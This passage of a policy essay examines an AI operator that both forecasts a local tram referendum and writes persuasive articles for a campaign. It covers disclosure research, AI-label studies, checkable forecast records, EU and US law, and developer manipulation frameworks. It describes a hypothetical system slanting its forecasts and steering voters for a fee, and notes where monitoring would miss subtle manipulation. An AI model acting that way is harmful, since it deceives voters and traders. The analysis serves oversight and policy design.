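A contract can protect the finance office, but the voters and traders who read the operator's articles don't have one. They depend on what the operator tells them and on what the law requires. An operator could disclose three things about an article on the tram:

- that an AI system wrote it;
- that the operator also forecasts the referendum;
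- that the operator has an outside stake, such as a bet or a fee from a campaign.

The first disclosure would be identical for an operator with a $100,000 success fee and one with no interest in trams. Readers learn from the second that the operator's accuracy record will look better if the vote goes the way it forecast. The third usually matters most, because a fee or a bet can be worth far more than a better accuracy score.

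### Admitting a conflict of interest

People may give worse advice after they disclose a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked participants to guess the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Advisers paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra $4.

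*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. The strategic explanation is that they expect people to discount their advice and exaggerate to make up for it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that their warning has made it fair to exaggerate. The strategic explanation could apply to any operator that wants to influence a budget or a vote. Moral licensing is a finding about people, and no study seems to have tested whether an AI model slants its advice more after disclosing a conflict. The paper also found a partial remedy. People discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice, so a newspaper that prints the operator's forecast could print an independent one next to it.

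Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Disclosure is less useful when the bias is subtle or unintentional, as it often is in medicine. A dual-role system can have the same problem. If writing for the Yes campaign has biased the model's forecast without anyone noticing, an operator who discloses the campaign's fee still can't tell readers how many points to subtract from the forecast.

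In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used another coin-jar experiment to study whether reputation keeps advisers honest after they disclose a conflict. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is a weaker safeguard in the referendum, because voters don't choose or pay the operator and may never learn what its honest forecast was.

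### Labelling content as AI-generated

Labeling an article as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. They rated their support for the policy before and after reading.

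The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than those with no label, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). They were 1.04 points less persuasive than messages with the human label, which was also not significant (p = 0.27). Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older participants were less persuaded by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label.

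The comparison with no label is more relevant to policy, since human writers wouldn't have to label their work. Based on the confidence interval, an AI label could remove at most about a fifth of a message's effect. If labels weakened the 4,000 chatbot conversations in the earlier example by that much, the tram measure's chance of passing would still rise from about 60% to almost 64%.

Some studies reached a different conclusion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. It also cites a study in which disclosure made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a reader can rate an argument as weak and still change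 their mind. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly, which is closer to what matters in a vote.

Participants in their experiment read only one short message each, on subjects about which few people had strong views. The label also described the model as an expert, which may have made the model seem more credible than a plain "AI-generated" notice would have. Gallegos and colleagues ran the experiment in July 2024 and call for a replication because attitudes to AI may change. No replication seems to have appeared in 2026.

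An AI label isn't a good way to protect a vote from persuasive articles, and it doesn't reveal who benefits from them. It can still be useful, because it lets readers see that they are reading AI-written material and helps researchers count how much of it is in circulation.

### Records that outsiders can check

A disclosure is more useful if someone can check it, and the simplest record to check is a forecast with a reliable date. An operator that doesn't want to influence voters can keep the forecast file secret and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. After the vote, the operator releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that it matches. The file should also include a long random number. Otherwise, a trader could calculate the code for every forecast from 0% to 100% and see which one matches.

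A hash proves that a forecast existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. An operator could publish the hashes of twenty forecasts and later release only the file for the most convenient one. An outside body can prevent this by accepting only one numbered forecast per question each day and reporting any gaps.

Three other records would help. A public archive could hold every article and advertisement, with its date, client and audience. For private chats, the archive could hold only the chatbot's instructions and the number of conversations, to protect voters' privacy. A register of interests could list the operator's bets, fees and shareholdings, with their start and end dates. An outside body could choose the forecasting questions and score every answer, so the operator couldn't omit its failures. ForecastBench and Metaculus already do much of this scoring for AI forecasters,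 though neither records what else a company publishes or owns.

Suppose that these records contained the following entries before the tram vote.

| Date | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Forecasts | The operator gives the measure a 60% chance, using version 4 of its model |
| 8 May | Interests | The Yes campaign promises the operator $100,000 if the measure passes |
| 10 May | Content | The operator publishes its first articles for the campaign |
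| 12 May | Forecasts | The operator raises its forecast to 72%, using version 5 |
| 12 May | Outside scores | Three independent forecasters average 61%, up from 60% on 1 May |

These records let anyone see that the operator's forecast rose by 12 points four days after the success fee began. Without them, the operator could claim that the forecast had been 72% since April. The timing doesn't prove manipulation, since the articles may have persuaded people or a new poll may have come out. But the independent forecasters had access to the same polls and articles, and their forecasts moved by only one point.

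An auditor could then run both versions of the model on the information available on 12 May. If version 4 produces 61% and version 5 produces 72%, the new version accounts for the change, and the operator has to explain why it switched just after taking on a client. If both produce 61%, the published number didn't come from either version.

Repeated forecast revisions in clients' favour are harder to explain innocently than a single one. Suppose an operator takes on 20 campaign clients over several years, and in 16 cases its forecast then moves in the client's favour relative to independent forecasts. If such moves were equally likely in either direction, 16 or more would favour the client by chance about 0.6% of the time.

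The register of interests is the weakest of these records, because an operator can leave out a bet or place it through someone else. The records serve mainly as a deterrent, and they help auditors and journalists more than they help a voter who reads a misleading article the night before the referendum.

### What the law requires

Several of the laws reviewed here cover part of the problem, but none was written for a company that both forecasts a vote and tries to influence it.

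| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI systems |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Sets safety requirements for AI systems meant to influence elections or referendums, among others |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | Requires notices for chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text |
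| EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | In force in full since 10 October 2025 | Requires labels that name the sponsor, and details of payments |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 20 | In force since July 2016 | Requires people who recommend investments to present information objectively and disclose their interests |
| US SEC proposal on predictive data analytics | Proposed in July 2023, withdrawn in June 2025 | Would have made brokers and advisers remove certain conflicts of interest |
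| US Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Rule 180.1 | In force | Ban fraud and manipulation in futures, swaps and related markets |
| CFTC rule on prediction markets | Proposed in June 2026 | Would clarify which event contracts exchanges may list |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An accurate article about tram fares would not meet these conditions, even if it changed thousands of votes. An invented story that the tram line would require demolishing a school might impair voters' judgment, but a regulator would still have to show that the result caused significant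 harm or was reasonably likely to.

The high-risk rules fit the referendum better. They cover AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", and require risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. They exclude systems whose output people don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. They would probably cover a campaign's chatbot, but might not cover a separate model that privately chose the chatbot's messages. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027.

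The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to label AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, people must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, so voters would know that the tram chatbot wasn't a person. Companies must also disclose deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. The European Commission (2026) interprets this to cover depictions of anything that could plausibly exist, even if nobody intends to deceive. A realistic picture of a tram blocking an ambulance would probably need a label even though the city has no trams yet.

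According to Pinsent Masons, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish AI-generated tram articles without a label if its editor approves each one. Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to reveal that they forecast the vote, work for a campaign or have bet on the result.

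The regulation on political advertising comes closer to requiring disclosure of an outside stake. It covers messages designed to influence a referendum, including a local one. If the Yes campaign paid for the articles, each would need a label identifying it as political advertising and naming the sponsor, and a notice that includes the amounts paid. Voters could then learn about the campaign's payments but not the operator's bets. The regulation exempts opinions published under editorial responsibility unless a third party pays for them. A newspaper that slanted its own coverage to improve its forecasting record would normally be exempt.

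Financial law addresses conflicts of interest more directly. Under Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation, anyone in the EU who recommends an investment must present the information objectively and disclose any interest they have in the investment. More detailed rules require professionals to say when a recommendation differs from one they made about the same investment in the previous 12 months. A similar duty for election forecasters would make it much harder to hide a revision from 60% to 72%.

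Under Article 12 of the same regulation, it is market manipulation to buy a financial instrument, publicly give an opinion on it and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict. An operator that bets on the tram and then publishes a forecast is doing something closely similar, but the rule applies only to financial instruments. It would cover an article that recommended shares in the tram's builder. A forecast of the vote alone isn't an investment recommendation, and a bet on a city referendum is unlikely to count as a financial instrument under EU law.

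In the United States, the closest proposal came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023. It covered technology that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If a firm's use of such technology put its own interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. The proposal addressed the risk that a company could use predictions about people to persuade them against their own interests. But it applied only to firms' dealings with investors, so it would not have protected voters, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. FINRA's rule on research analysts remains in force but also covers only the securities business.

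US rules on prediction markets protect traders better from lies than from influence over the event. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges such as Kalshi. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 bans intentional or reckless fraud in connection with the contracts it oversees, including false statements of important facts. Suppose a contract pays out if a tram measure passes. An operator that published a fake poll to lower the contract's price, then bought the contract, would seriously risk breaking this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an operator that bought the contract and then published accurate articles that helped the measure pass.

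According to Katten, exchanges may also list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and the CFTC issued an advisory on this requirement before its 2026 proposal. The requirement could keep a contract on a small city's referendum off an exchange, which would remove the chance to profit from a bet there. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the proposed rule, CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), concerns the types of contract that exchanges may list. The rule therefore wouldn't separate forecasters from publishers.

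Rules on fees, bets and false statements may already cover the most harmful cases, which weakens the case for a special rule for dual-role systems. But each of those rules applies only in particular circumstances, such as when a campaign pays the operator or the operator holds a position in a regulated market. They might not apply to an operator that publishes accurate articles and gains only a better forecasting record. Voters then wouldn't learn that the company telling them the tram is likely to win is also writing articles in favor of it.

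### Developers' own rules

AI developers have their own rules, but the strictest ones concern harm on a much larger scale than one city's vote. Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google describes the threshold as exploratory. A model that reached it would need tighter security and a review of its safeguards before public release.

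To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to an AI system or a comparison without AI, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour again. Only some of the AI systems have explicit instructions to steer people. The tests measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. These measurements are useful for a dual-role system, but the harm from a chatbot that raised the tram's chances by four points would probably be far from severe.

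The framework also mainly addresses misuse by outsiders. It requires safeguards against misuse for external releases but not for internal use, and it treats background checks and access restrictions as enough protection against misuse by insiders. If a developer used its own unreleased model to forecast a vote and write about it, these safeguards would do little to protect voters.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Persuasion was one of four risks tracked under the first version, and OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category when the company dropped it in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or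 seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

Critics objected to the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion but argues that OpenAI is still responsible too. The old framework's highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which would be dangerous well beyond politics. OpenAI's definition excludes most election harms, since a referendum can be stolen without anyone dying. That explains why persuasion didn't fit the framework, but it is a weak reason to stop measuring persuasion.

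OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, does list harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets risk levels for the other three but not for manipulation, which the company thinks it can better control by monitoring how people use its models after release. Monitoring could detect a campaign that ran thousands of fake accounts, but it would be less likely to catch a newspaper that asked for slightly favourable articles and published them under its own name.

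In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The reasons reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) concern cybersecurity, not persuasion.

Policies on political content apply more directly to the referendum. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to bans on using its products to manipulate political views and on using them for political campaigning or lobbying. Writing for the Yes campaign would break the second ban even if every article were accurate. Anthropic narrowed its policy in September 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign content with restrictions on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. Under the new policy, an honest article for the Yes campaign would generally be allowed, but using a model to work out which voters should receive it might not be.

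Usage policies work only if developers enforce them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models almost never refused to argue their assigned side, although the models may not have classified policy questions in a survey as campaigning. A developer may also be unable to tell that a request for "a clear article on the benefits of trams" comes from an operator with a forecast or a bet to protect. Because usage policies govern what customers do, they offer little protection when the developer is also the forecaster and the publisher.
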